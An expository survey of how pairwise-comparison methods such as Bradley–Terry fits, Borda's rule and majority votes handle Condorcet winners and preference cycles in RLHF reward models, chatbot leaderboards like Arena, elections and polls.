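| Missing pair | Fitted order | Predicted result for the missing pair | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | b, a, c | b wins 86% | a wins 60% |
| a and c | a, b, c | a wins 93% | a wins 60% |
| b and c | a, then b and c tied | 50% each | b wins 90% |

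To save money, some tests of language models leave out most pairs. They compare every model with a single "anchor" model and rank the models by their results against it. With three alternatives, choosing c as the anchor means never comparing a with b, which is the case shown in the first row of the table.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares rankings from different anchors with the ranking from all pairs, using a language model as the judge. It measures agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. For nine of the anchors, tau ranges from 0.913 to 0.957, so about 2 to 4 per cent of pairs are ordered differently in the two rankings. The choice among these nine anchors therefore made only a small difference, although a few changes near the top could matter to someone choosing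 a single model.

### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why training on human feedback works well if its scoring step violates the Condorcet criterion. They argue that the Bradley–Terry fit finds the Condorcet winner under the conditions in which developers usually collect data, with only one label per comparison because a second would double the cost.

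The theorem assumes that, for a given prompt, exactly one person labels each pair of answers. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. The theorem also assumes that the fit can adjust each answer's score freely. Under these assumptions, if one answer wins all its labelled comparisons, the fit ranks it first. If the labels agree with some ranking of all the answers, the fit returns that ranking.

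The theorem follows from the link with Borda. With one label per pair, every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents. Ranking by number of wins is Copeland's rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first. (The fit again needs a small penalty on large scores.)

The Condorcet winner in the theorem is the winner among the collected labels, which may differ from the winner in the population. A single label records one person's choice, and that person may be in the minority. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a to each of nine rivals, and a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair. The chance that a wins all nine of its comparisons is 0.6⁹, or about 1 per cent. If the rivals are evenly matched among themselves, the chance that one of them wins all its comparisons is about 1.4 per cent. In the other 97.6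 per cent of cases, the labels contain no Condorcet winner, so the theorem guarantees nothing about which option comes first.

With only three alternatives, a does better but is no more likely to win than b. With three independent labels from the population of three groups, a wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, b with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and c with probability 0.04. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, the labels form a cycle.

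Over many such datasets, a would win 1.2 comparisons on average and b would win 1.3. These averages are the Borda totals, because the chance of winning a single label is the pooled win rate. Counting wins among single labels therefore applies Copeland's rule to the labels, but gives only a noisy estimate of the population's Borda totals.

One person may also label all the pairs for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of asking labelers to rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. If the labeler's ranking is consistent, their favourite is always the Condorcet winner in the labels. The chance that this favourite is also the population's Condorcet winner equals the share of people who rank the population's winner first. That share is 60 per cent in the population of three groups, but it can be zero when there are more alternatives.

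The theorem also assumes free scores, which is doubtful for a reward model. A neural network gives similar scores to similar answers, so it effectively pools their labels. If 100 people each label a different pair, but every pair compares a detailed answer with a brief one, the network will probably learn something close to the average of the 100 labels. Its training data then behave like pooled win rates between 0 and 1, and the argument for Copeland's rule no longer applies.

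Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the Condorcet criterion "largely incidental" and don't present single labels as a reliable safeguard. They recommend majority votes when a pair has several labels.

### Majority votes over many labels

One proposal is to have several people label each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The model is then fitted to one result per pair and again ranks alternatives by their number of wins. In the population of three groups, an accurate majority vote gives alternative a two wins, b one and c none. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method meets the Condorcet criterion if everyone provides a complete ranking and the scores are unconstrained. It also respects unanimous preferences, which fitting to single labels may fail to do. For example, if three pairs have one label each and those labels form a cycle, the fit gives all three alternatives the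 same score, even though each pair's only label is trivially unanimous.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent chatbot developers already reduce labels to majority votes, treating the size of the majority as noise.

Unlike single labels, majority votes become more accurate with more labels. The next table again uses the alternative that 60 per cent of people prefer to each of nine rivals, and all labels are independent.

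| Labels per pair | Chance that the majority vote is right for one pair | Chance that a wins all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 11 | 75% | 8% |
| 25 | 85% | 22% |
| 101 | 98% | 83% |

A handful of labels is not enough to identify a 60 per cent majority reliably. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so collecting 101 labels per pair requires 4,545 labels for a single prompt. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their proposal is that it needs more labelers and data.

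Majority votes also make the winner less sensitive to how often each alternative appears. Once alternative a beats every rival with a recorded win rate of 1, it has the highest weighted Borda score no matter how often each alternative is drawn. The method still needs a result for every pair, and it cannot correct a majority that noise or uneven sampling of people has reversed.

### Chatbot leaderboards

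Public leaderboards combine several of these problems, because they fit one Bradley–Terry model to votes from different people on different tasks. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 and is now called Arena, is the best known. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard for questions about scientific literature. That leaderboard counts a tie as half a win for each side, as a Borda score does.

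Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains how Arena chooses pairs. Each public chatbot usually has the same chance of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. At least one chatbot in every pair must be public, and at least 20 per cent of votes must compare two public ones. Developers can test several unreleased versions anonymously. Arena lists a chatbot after at least 1,000 votes and retires some older ones. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules but describes the exceptions to equal sampling only in general terms.

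Both policies state that Arena reweights the votes so that the scores "remain unbiased", whatever the sampling probabilities. Arena, which was called LMArena when it published its ranking software, describes the reweighting as a way to treat chatbots with fewer votes fairly. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, different sampling probabilities lead to the same scores even without reweighting, given enough votes. If the model is incorrect, reweighting can remove the effect of uneven sampling, but the scores still depend on Arena's target weights.

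In the population of three groups, a leaderboard could reduce c's share to below a quarter by showing the two leading chatbots, a and b, more often. The Condorcet winner, a, would then come first. Reweighting the votes so that every pair counted equally would put b back on top. Even with equal weights, the order can change when a developer adds a near-copy of an existing chatbot or Arena retires an old one.

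Arena gives each chatbot a unique rank by score and a range of possible ranks. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of chatbots whose confidence intervals lie entirely above this chatbot's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other chatbots whose intervals reach above its lower end. These intervals reflect the limited number of votes, so they narrow as votes accumulate, even if the model is wrong. With enough equally spread votes from the three groups, b's interval would lie entirely above a's, and the leaderboard would show b as the clear leader although a beats it 60 to 40.

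*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) questions whether Arena's sampling is fair and points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes an unbiased choice of comparisons. In a passage Willison quotes on his blog, the researchers say they began the study after noticing that their own open-weight model appeared much less often than proprietary ones. They then learned that some developers were privately testing several versions. If a developer publishes only the version with the highest score, part of its lead may be luck. Arena replied that the study greatly overstates the effect, and that resubmitting an identical model gives scores within the expected margin of error.

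The largest test of the single-score assumption on Arena's data suggests that the assumption distorts individual comparisons more than the overall order. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that votes between closely related chatbots are more one-sided than the scores predict. Meta's Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their direct comparisons, excluding ties. Their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3 per cent.

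Bakshi and colleagues fitted a constant that multiplies the score gap between related chatbots. The best-fitting multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Sampling around launch dates doesn't seem to explain why these multipliers exceed 1. They barely changed when each chatbot had a separate score for every week, and unrelated chatbots that launched within two weeks of each other showed no such effect.

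One possible explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Hidden context could also be an explanation, because if voters disagree about features that two siblings share, the disagreement affects comparisons with other chatbots but not comparisons between the siblings. The researchers cannot separate these explanations with Arena's data.

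Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89 per cent of the votes are between unrelated chatbots. No chatbot moves by more than three places, and the largest change in score is 8 points, which corresponds to a win rate of just over 51 per cent between two otherwise equal chatbots. The correction addresses only this one departure from the model, so it could still be that a Condorcet winner ranks below first place for other reasons.

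Indirect evidence is a poor substitute for direct comparisons when a developer wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on their fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues could estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points from about 260 direct votes. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many the developer collected.

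## How common are cycles and missed Condorcet winners, and how are they detected?

Constructed populations show that majorities can form a cycle and that a fitted score can rank a Condorcet winner second, but not how often either happens. Theorists have calculated the probabilities for simple distributions of rankings, and others have counted cases in real votes. The calculated probabilities are mostly higher than the observed frequencies because the simplest models make every pair of alternatives a near tie.

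### When every ranking is equally likely

The classic calculation assumes that each voter holds a random ranking, with all rankings equally likely, which social choice theorists call *impartial culture*. With three alternatives and three voters, a cycle occurs only if the voters hold the three rotations of one ranking. That happens in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the chance rises to about 8.8 per cent.

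This limit follows from the majority margins of a over b, b over c, and c over a. With many voters, the margins are approximately normally distributed, and any two of them have a correlation of −1/3. A cycle occurs when all three have the same sign, which has a probability of

1/4 − 3/(2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

Under the same approximation, with three alternatives and many voters, a Condorcet winner exists about 91.2 per cent of the time, and Borda's rule ranks it first in about 90.1 per cent of those cases. So out of 100 such elections, about 82 have a Condorcet winner that Borda's rule ranks first, 9 have one that it ranks second, and 9 have none. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair would give the same results.

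A Condorcet winner is less likely to exist when there are more alternatives. In simulations with 25 voters, 8.4 per cent of elections with three alternatives had no Condorcet winner, compared with 24.2 per cent with five and 47.5 per cent with ten.

Impartial culture is close to a worst case. It implies that every pair of alternatives is tied in the population the voters are drawn from, so chance decides which one leads. With 10,000 voters, the winner of a pair typically gets about 50.4 per cent of the votes.

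A different assumption is that every division of the population among the six rankings of three alternatives is equally likely. Of these divisions, 6.25 per cent produce a cycle, and Liu and colleagues got about 6 per cent in a simulation. Most of these cycles don't depend on near ties, but there is no particular reason to think that all divisions are equally likely in real populations.

### Many answers and few labelers

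In the same paper, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, Liu and colleagues show that under impartial culture, with a fixed number of labelers (three or more), the chance of a cycle among n chatbot answers is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

Dividing the answers into separate sets of three shows why. With three labelers, each set has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With 30 answers there are ten sets, and the chance that at least one forms a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44 per cent. With 300 answers it is 99.7 per cent. The true chances are higher, because a cycle can also form among answers from different sets.

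With m labelers, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks as n grows, in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉) apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is n^(−1/2) for three labelers, n^(−2/3) for five, and n^(−1) for any even number.

A rough argument explains the rate for three labelers. An answer is the Condorcet winner only if no rival is above it in two of the three rankings. This typically requires every labeler to rank it among their top √n answers, which has a probability of about n^(−1/2) for each labeler and n^(−3/2) for all three. Summing over the n answers gives a probability of about n^(−1/2) that a Condorcet winner exists.

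Liu and colleagues prove that both results also hold in the Luce model, which allows some answers to be more popular than others. Each answer has a positive weight, and a labeler ranks the answers from the top down, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of answers grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences.

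That conclusion is correct for the majorities within a small panel of labelers, but not for the population they come from. In the Luce model, a random person ranks a above b with probability w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)), the Bradley–Terry formula, where w is an answer's weight. If the weights differ, the population's majorities follow the order of the weights, and a single score can reproduce every win rate. The population therefore has no cycle, and the cycles in the panel arise because it has so few labelers.

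For example, suppose that answers a, b and c have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, a beats b and b beats c with win rates of two thirds, and a beats c with a win rate of 0.8. A panel of three labelers produces a cycle 2.5 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 less than 0.1 per cent. If the weights are equal, the chance of a cycle instead rises from 5.6 per cent with three labelers to 8.7 per cent with 101.

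A small panel can also miss a very popular answer. An answer with ten times the weight of every rival wins 91 per cent of its comparisons in the population. But if three labelers compared it with 1,000 rivals, about 23 rivals on average would beat it by at least two votes to one.

*On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (2002) separately examines how often a voting procedure applied to a sample agrees with the majorities in the population. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, adding labelers eventually removes the cycles. But if the developer keeps adding answers, some will have nearly equal weights, and ordering them correctly will take more and more labelers.

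### Cycles in elections and polls

Large elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 ranked-choice elections, or about 1.1 per cent. In another 52, ranked-choice voting doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, no matter how many of each voter's rankings are counted. Ranked-choice voting eliminates candidates based on first choices, so this figure doesn't show how often Borda's rule would miss the Condorcet winner.

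*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes a majority cycle in which Manigo beat Hutchinson, Hutchinson beat Resnick, and Resnick beat Manigo. Manigo's majority over Hutchinson was only 11,370 to 11,322. The paper mentions just one earlier cycle among hundreds of ranked-choice elections, in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. It notes that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates.

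Cycles also seem rare in opinion polls. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) examined 253 election polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. There are exceptions. For example, *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to choose between possible prime ministers two at a time.

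Cycles are more common in small votes. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service is a free website where people can run ranked polls on any subject. *BallotRank* reports a Condorcet winner in 73.62 per cent of 22,309 of its polls, although some of the rest may have ties instead of cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in an earlier set of polls in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

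We would expect cycles to become less common as polls grow if the underlying populations rarely have cycles, although large polls may also differ from small ones in other ways, such as the number of alternatives. Spatial models of elections, which place voters and candidates on a map of political positions and assume that voters prefer nearby candidates, predict the same pattern. In one such model with three candidates, the chance of a cycle is 5 per cent with 100 voters, 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06 per cent with 10,000.

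Some older estimates are higher. Across 37 studies covering 265 elections, 25 elections (9.4 per cent) had a cycle. That rate is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle than one that doesn't.

The broadest collection, in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), also includes data that don't come from elections. Of its "elections", 86 per cent have a Condorcet winner, and another 8 per cent have an alternative that ties with at least one rival and loses to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every alternative loses to some other, so there must be a cycle. For rankings of cities, the three figures are 37, 28 and 35 per cent.

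In the same collection, each voting rule studied selects an existing Condorcet winner at least 88 per cent of the time overall. Borda's rule does worst on Formula 1 races and seasons, at 77 per cent. The overall figure is close to the 90 per cent expected under impartial culture, but it may not apply to pooled judgements of products or chatbot answers, because sporting results aren't people's preferences.

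### Evidence from chatbot preferences

Chatbot answers can differ in many ways at once, so cycles could be more common among them than among a few well-known politicians. Counting cycles requires at least three answers to the same prompt, with several people judging every pair. Many preference datasets don't meet these requirements. Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, for example, has only two answers for each conversation, so it can't contain a cycle.

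The Habermas Machine rankings are more useful because five people ranked the same four statements on each question. Nasipuri and colleagues found a score that reversed only 1.72 per cent of the non-unanimous majority preferences. Any score must reverse at least one such preference in every cycle. The 500 questions have six pairs of statements each, so there are at most 3,000 such preferences, of which the score reversed at most about 52. At most about 52 questions, or 10 per cent, can therefore contain a cycle.

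The true share may be much lower, because the score may also have reversed majorities on questions without a cycle. With only five people per question, some of the cycles would probably disappear in a larger sample.

### Metrics as voters

Some researchers look for cycles in evaluations of AI models by treating each performance metric as a voter. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 language models and MMLU, a test with questions on 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, for example, three metrics rank three of the models as follows.

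| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In one such cycle, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics.

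A subject counts toward the 51 if the search finds a single cycle, so the figure is less striking than it sounds. If the metrics ranked the 23 models at random, about 98 of the 1,771 possible sets of three models would form a cycle for each choice of three metrics. The figure therefore shows that most subjects contain a cycle, but not that a typical set of three models forms one. Gordienko and colleagues also found that in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which rules out cycles.

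A smaller evaluation, in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found no cycles among four language models tested on how well they recognise commitments in Japanese companies' answers to investors. The 45 "voters" were combinations of five sets of instructions, three randomness settings and three metrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the Condorcet winner, and the Bradley–Terry model and Borda's rule both ranked it first. But four models form only four sets of three in which a cycle could occur, and the voters were far from independent, since each set of model outputs supplied three voters, one for each metric.

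Neither result is evidence about how often people's preferences form cycles. Researchers choose how many metrics to include for each quality, whereas the mix of people in a population doesn't depend on the study. If Gordienko and colleagues added two more metrics that ranked the models in the same order as accuracy, that order would have three of five votes and the cycle in formal logic would disappear. A cycle among metrics would predict a cycle in human choices only if people judged by one metric at a time and used each metric equally often.

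### Measuring each win rate

To tell whether a dataset has a cycle or a missed Condorcet winner, an analyst must first estimate the uncertainty of each win rate. With n independent labels, the 95 per cent margin of error for a win rate near one half is about 0.98/√n. If a wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with b, the analyst needs 385 labels for the confidence interval to exclude 50 per cent.

Even 385 labels are often too few. If the true win rate is 55 per cent, about half of all samples will have a lower observed rate, and their intervals will include 50 per cent. The last column of the table gives the number of labels needed for an 80 per cent chance that the interval lies above 50 per cent.

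| True win rate | Labels for a margin of error equal to the lead | Labels for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9,604 | about 19,600 |
| 55% | 385 | 783 |
| 60% | 97 | 194 |
| 70% | 25 | 47 |

These numbers apply to each pair. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so 385 labels for each would require 17,325 in total.

Repeated answers from the same people contain less information than answers from different people. If 77 people each judge a pair five times and give the same answer each time, the 385 labels represent only 77 independent choices, and the margin of error is 11 percentage points instead of 5. An analyst who doesn't know which labels came from the same person can't correct for this.

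### Looking for a winner or a cycle

The next step is to look for a row of the pairwise matrix in which every win rate is above one half. An analyst can then declare that alternative the Condorcet winner only if the interval for each of its win rates lies entirely above one half. This rarely produces a false winner but often misses a real one. Suppose an alternative wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of nine rivals, and each pair has 194 labels from different people. Each interval has an 80 per cent chance of lying above one half, but the chance that all nine do is only 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 380 labels per pair.

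If no row qualifies, there may be a cycle or too few labels. To establish a three-way cycle, the analyst needs all three majorities to be clear. Counting cycles among the observed majorities can be very misleading. If every pair is truly tied and different people judge each pair, any three alternatives form a cycle with a probability of 25 per cent, no matter how many labels each pair has. This is higher than the 8.8 per cent under impartial culture because separate groups judge the pairs, which makes the margins independent. Ten alternatives form 120 sets of three, so ties alone would produce 30 cycles on average.

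More labels don't help if noise or uneven sampling of people has reversed a majority. Checking that the three win rates around a possible cycle add up to between 1 and 2 can expose some uneven sampling, but this check also needs enough data. In the earlier example with two groups and uneven sampling, the win rates were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2.2. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.08, so the excess over 2 is clear. With 50, it is about 0.11, so chance could plausibly explain the excess. A milder imbalance can leave the sum between 1 and 2.

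### Comparing predicted and observed win rates

An analyst who has fitted a Bradley–Terry model can compare its predictions with the observed win rates. A standard test squares each prediction error, divides the square by the variance expected from sampling, and adds up the results. In the population of three groups (60 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 10 per cent cba), each of the three predictions is wrong by about 0.14. With 100 comparisons per pair and observed rates equal to the true ones, the total is about 27, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. The model ranks b first, but the test shows that it doesn't describe the data.

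In *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) measure the error for each pair as the difference between the actual and predicted log-odds, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the population of three groups, a's actual odds against b are 1.5 to 1, about 1.7 times the predicted odds, so the difference in log-odds is 0.55. This measure gives more weight to errors when win rates are near 0 or 100 per cent, where a small change in the win rate means a large change in the log-odds.

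Their example of three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively shows why the comparison matters. If each pair plays equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three players the same score and predicts that every game is even, although each pairing always has the same winner. If rock and scissors meet more often than the other pairs, the model ranks rock first.

A model can fit poorly even when its ranking is right, for example because people's errors don't follow the logistic curve or because near-copies have unusually one-sided results, as on Arena's leaderboard. With millions of votes, a test can also detect deviations from the model that are too small to matter. The analyst therefore has to check whether the fitted order contradicts any well-measured majority, as it does for a and b in the population of three groups. Even a good fit doesn't test the model's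 predictions for pairs that nobody compared.

### Separating scores from cycles

Hodge decomposition splits a pairwise matrix into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. It first converts each win rate into log-odds, M(a,b) = log(p(a,b)/p(b,a)). If every pair has data and all pairs have equal weight, an alternative's score is its average log-odds against all alternatives, including zero for itself. The score part for a pair is the difference between the two scores, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

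In the population of three groups, this gives scores of 0.27 for a, 0.60 for b and −0.87 for c.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| b over c | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| c over a | −0.41 | −1.14 | 0.73 |

The cyclic part has the same size for each pair and favours a over b, b over c, and c over a. It accounts for about 31 per cent of the total squared log-odds, although the majorities contain no cycle. Between a and b, the cyclic part is larger than b's lead in score, so a wins. Between c and a, it is smaller than a's lead, so a wins again. If it were larger than that lead, the majorities would form a cycle and a would no longer be the Condorcet winner.

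A large cyclic part can therefore indicate a cycle, a missed Condorcet winner, or just an inaccurate prediction for some pair. In Condorcet's population of three equal groups, all the scores are zero, so the log-odds are entirely cyclic. The split also depends on using log-odds, which are infinite if one alternative in a pair wins every comparison, so small samples need some adjustment.

Sampling error also creates cyclic parts. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) addresses this with a Bayesian version that gives a range of plausible values for each part. With ten alternatives, the cyclic part has 36 independent components, compared with 9 for the scores. The model treats most of the cyclic components as close to zero unless the data clearly show otherwise. It can also estimate how much of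 each part comes from recorded features of a pair, such as a difference in length.

Their method gives the probability that the true win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity or either of two weaker conditions. Suppose a beats b and b beats c. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that a doesn't lose to c, which rules out cycles. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires a's win rate against c to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates. The population of three groups meets both weaker conditions, but its fit ranks b first instead of the Condorcet winner, so a high probability of weak transitivity doesn't rule out a missed Condorcet winner.

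Okahara and colleagues report accurate estimates in simulations and apply the method to two animal dominance datasets. Their estimates for pairs that nobody compared still depend on the model's assumptions.

### Models that allow cycles

Another approach is to fit a model that can represent cycles and check whether it predicts new comparisons better than the Bradley–Terry model. Spearing and colleagues add an adjustment for each pair, but let many pairs share the same value to avoid overfitting. Their model predicted American League baseball results better than the Bradley–Terry model in each of nine seasons.

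Models that allow cycles can be hard to fit. Makhijani and Ugander consider models that describe each alternative by a list of numbers and compute a win rate from two such lists. They prove that such a model can't produce a cycle if the logarithm of the win rate is a concave function of these numbers, a condition that makes the best fit easy to find. An algorithm for fitting a model that allows cycles may therefore settle on a poor fit and miss a cycle in the data.

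Lee and Chen (*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, 2025) avoid the difficulty by estimating the whole table of log-odds instead of a list of numbers for each alternative. They limit the table's complexity by assuming that a few patterns explain most of it. This makes the best fit easy to find, and the method can work even when the data include only a small share of the pairs.

Lee and Chen applied it to the computer game StarCraft II, where players can choose among many strategies. In the model that predicted results best, more than 70 per cent of the sets of three players violated stochastic transitivity. This figure covers more than cycles, because their definition also counts any case in which one player does better against the stronger of two opponents than against the weaker, however small the difference.

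### Estimating a spread of utilities

The methods described so far need several comparisons among the same alternatives, but a reward model's training data may contain each answer only once. Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* looks for hidden context in such data. A neural network gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score, to reflect how much the answer's value varies with the hidden context.

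In the simpler of two versions, each distribution is normal with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted win rate is

p(a,b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network learns the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. The other version divides the range of utilities into fixed levels and estimates a probability for each level.

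Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a dataset with r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers explain. It equals the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average σ². They attribute the rest of the variation to hidden context. They trained models on each half of Anthropic's dataset and on both halves together.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², version with fixed levels |
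|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two criteria lowers r² in both versions, even though the models receive no information about which criterion a rater used. In a simpler test with simulated data, the utility of some alternatives depended on a hidden coin toss, and the method correctly gave those alternatives a large spread.

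The spread can also identify individual answers that do well by one criterion and badly by another. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. When they ranked answers by the lowest 1 per cent of the distribution in the version with fixed levels, the figure fell to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

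A low r² could come from lasting disagreement, different criteria or momentary noise, and the value alone can't distinguish between them. It also depends on how much the answers differ in quality and on which version of the method is used. The two versions give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness data. r² is therefore most useful for comparing similar datasets with the same version.

Distributional preference learning is also poorly suited to finding cycles. In the version that uses normal distributions, a beats b exactly when a has the higher mean, so the predicted majorities follow the order of the means and can't form a cycle. The version with fixed levels can produce cycles, as nontransitive dice do. But it treats the utilities of different answers as independent, so the limit of about 62 per cent applies, and the model can't reproduce Condorcet's cycle of two-thirds majorities.

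## Should a Condorcet winner be ranked first when one exists?

In the population of three groups (60 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 10 per cent cba), a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, but the Borda score and the Bradley–Terry fit put b first. Both rankings follow from the same win rates, so whether a or b should be first depends on what the ranking is for.

### A direct vote

The simplest argument for ranking a Condorcet winner first is that any other choice would lose a direct vote to it. If an electorate or a developer picks b, 60 per cent of people would rather have a. Foley and Maskin (2025) call this the majority will principle in *Condorcet Voting*. Any rule that breaks the Condorcet criterion will sometimes violate this principle.

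Foley and Maskin also argue that Condorcet winners tend to be good compromises. In their example, 45 per cent of voters rank Red, Purple, Blue, 25 per cent rank Purple, Red, Blue, and 30 per cent rank Blue, Purple, Red. Red wins an ordinary election, but Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. This is a good reason to prefer Condorcet's criterion to an ordinary election, but not to Borda's rule, which also elects Purple.

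In the population of three groups, the appeal to compromise favours Borda, because forty per cent of people rank a last and nobody ranks b last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over wins in particular pairs. They also report the classic complaint that such a rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

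The Condorcet criterion uses only the direction of each majority. Borda's rule also uses its size, so b gets credit for beating c by 90 to 10. A defender of a can reply that nobody proposes to choose c, so results against c shouldn't decide between a and b.

### Whether a third alternative should matter

The economist Kenneth Arrow turned this reply into a general condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that the order of two alternatives should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, no rule can meet this condition while also ranking the alternatives consistently whatever people prefer, respecting unanimity and avoiding making one person a dictator. Condorcet rules must therefore violate independence, but they can do so only in cases that involve cycles. A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner if any other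 alternative drops out.

Borda's rule violates independence even without a cycle. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example in which 45 per cent of people hold x ≻ z ≻ y and 55 per cent hold y ≻ x ≻ z. With two points for a first place and one for a second, x leads y by 145 points to 110. If the first group moves z to last place, so that it holds x ≻ y ≻ z, y leads by 155 to 145, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

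Maskin thinks this is acceptable, because the position of z carries information about how strongly people feel. Someone who places z between x and y probably sees a bigger difference between x and y than someone who places them next to each other. Maskin proves that this holds on average if an observer has no reason to treat the three alternatives differently before seeing the rankings.

Suppose, for example, that each person's three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A first choice is then worth 0.75 on average, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0.25. These values are equally spaced, like Borda's points. In the population of three groups, b therefore has a higher expected average utility than a, 0.575 compared with 0.55.

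But the equal spacing depends on that distribution. If most utilities are small and a few are large, first choices deserve extra weight. With exponentially distributed utilities that average 1, a first choice is worth about 1.83, a second 0.83 and a last 0.33. The expected averages are then 1.23 for a and 1.13 for b, so a, the Condorcet winner, leads. Maskin's argument shows that the utility gap between two options is larger on average when another option is ranked between them, but not that it is twice as large.

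Maskin replaces Arrow's independence condition with a weaker one, under which the order of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks them and how many alternatives that person places between them. This still rules out the kind of spoiler that affects ordinary elections, where a new favourite takes first-place votes from a similar candidate. If a voter moves a third alternative from last place to first, x and y each drop one place, and the number of alternatives between them stays the same.

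Maskin then proves that the Borda rule is the only one that satisfies both the weaker condition and several milder ones. The rule must produce a ranking for any set of preferences, treat all people alike and all alternatives alike, and respond in the right direction when an alternative gains support. Its ranking must not change abruptly when the population changes slightly. If several separate populations produce the same strict ranking, the top alternative in that ranking must also come first when the populations are combined. The theorem assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite numbers of voters.

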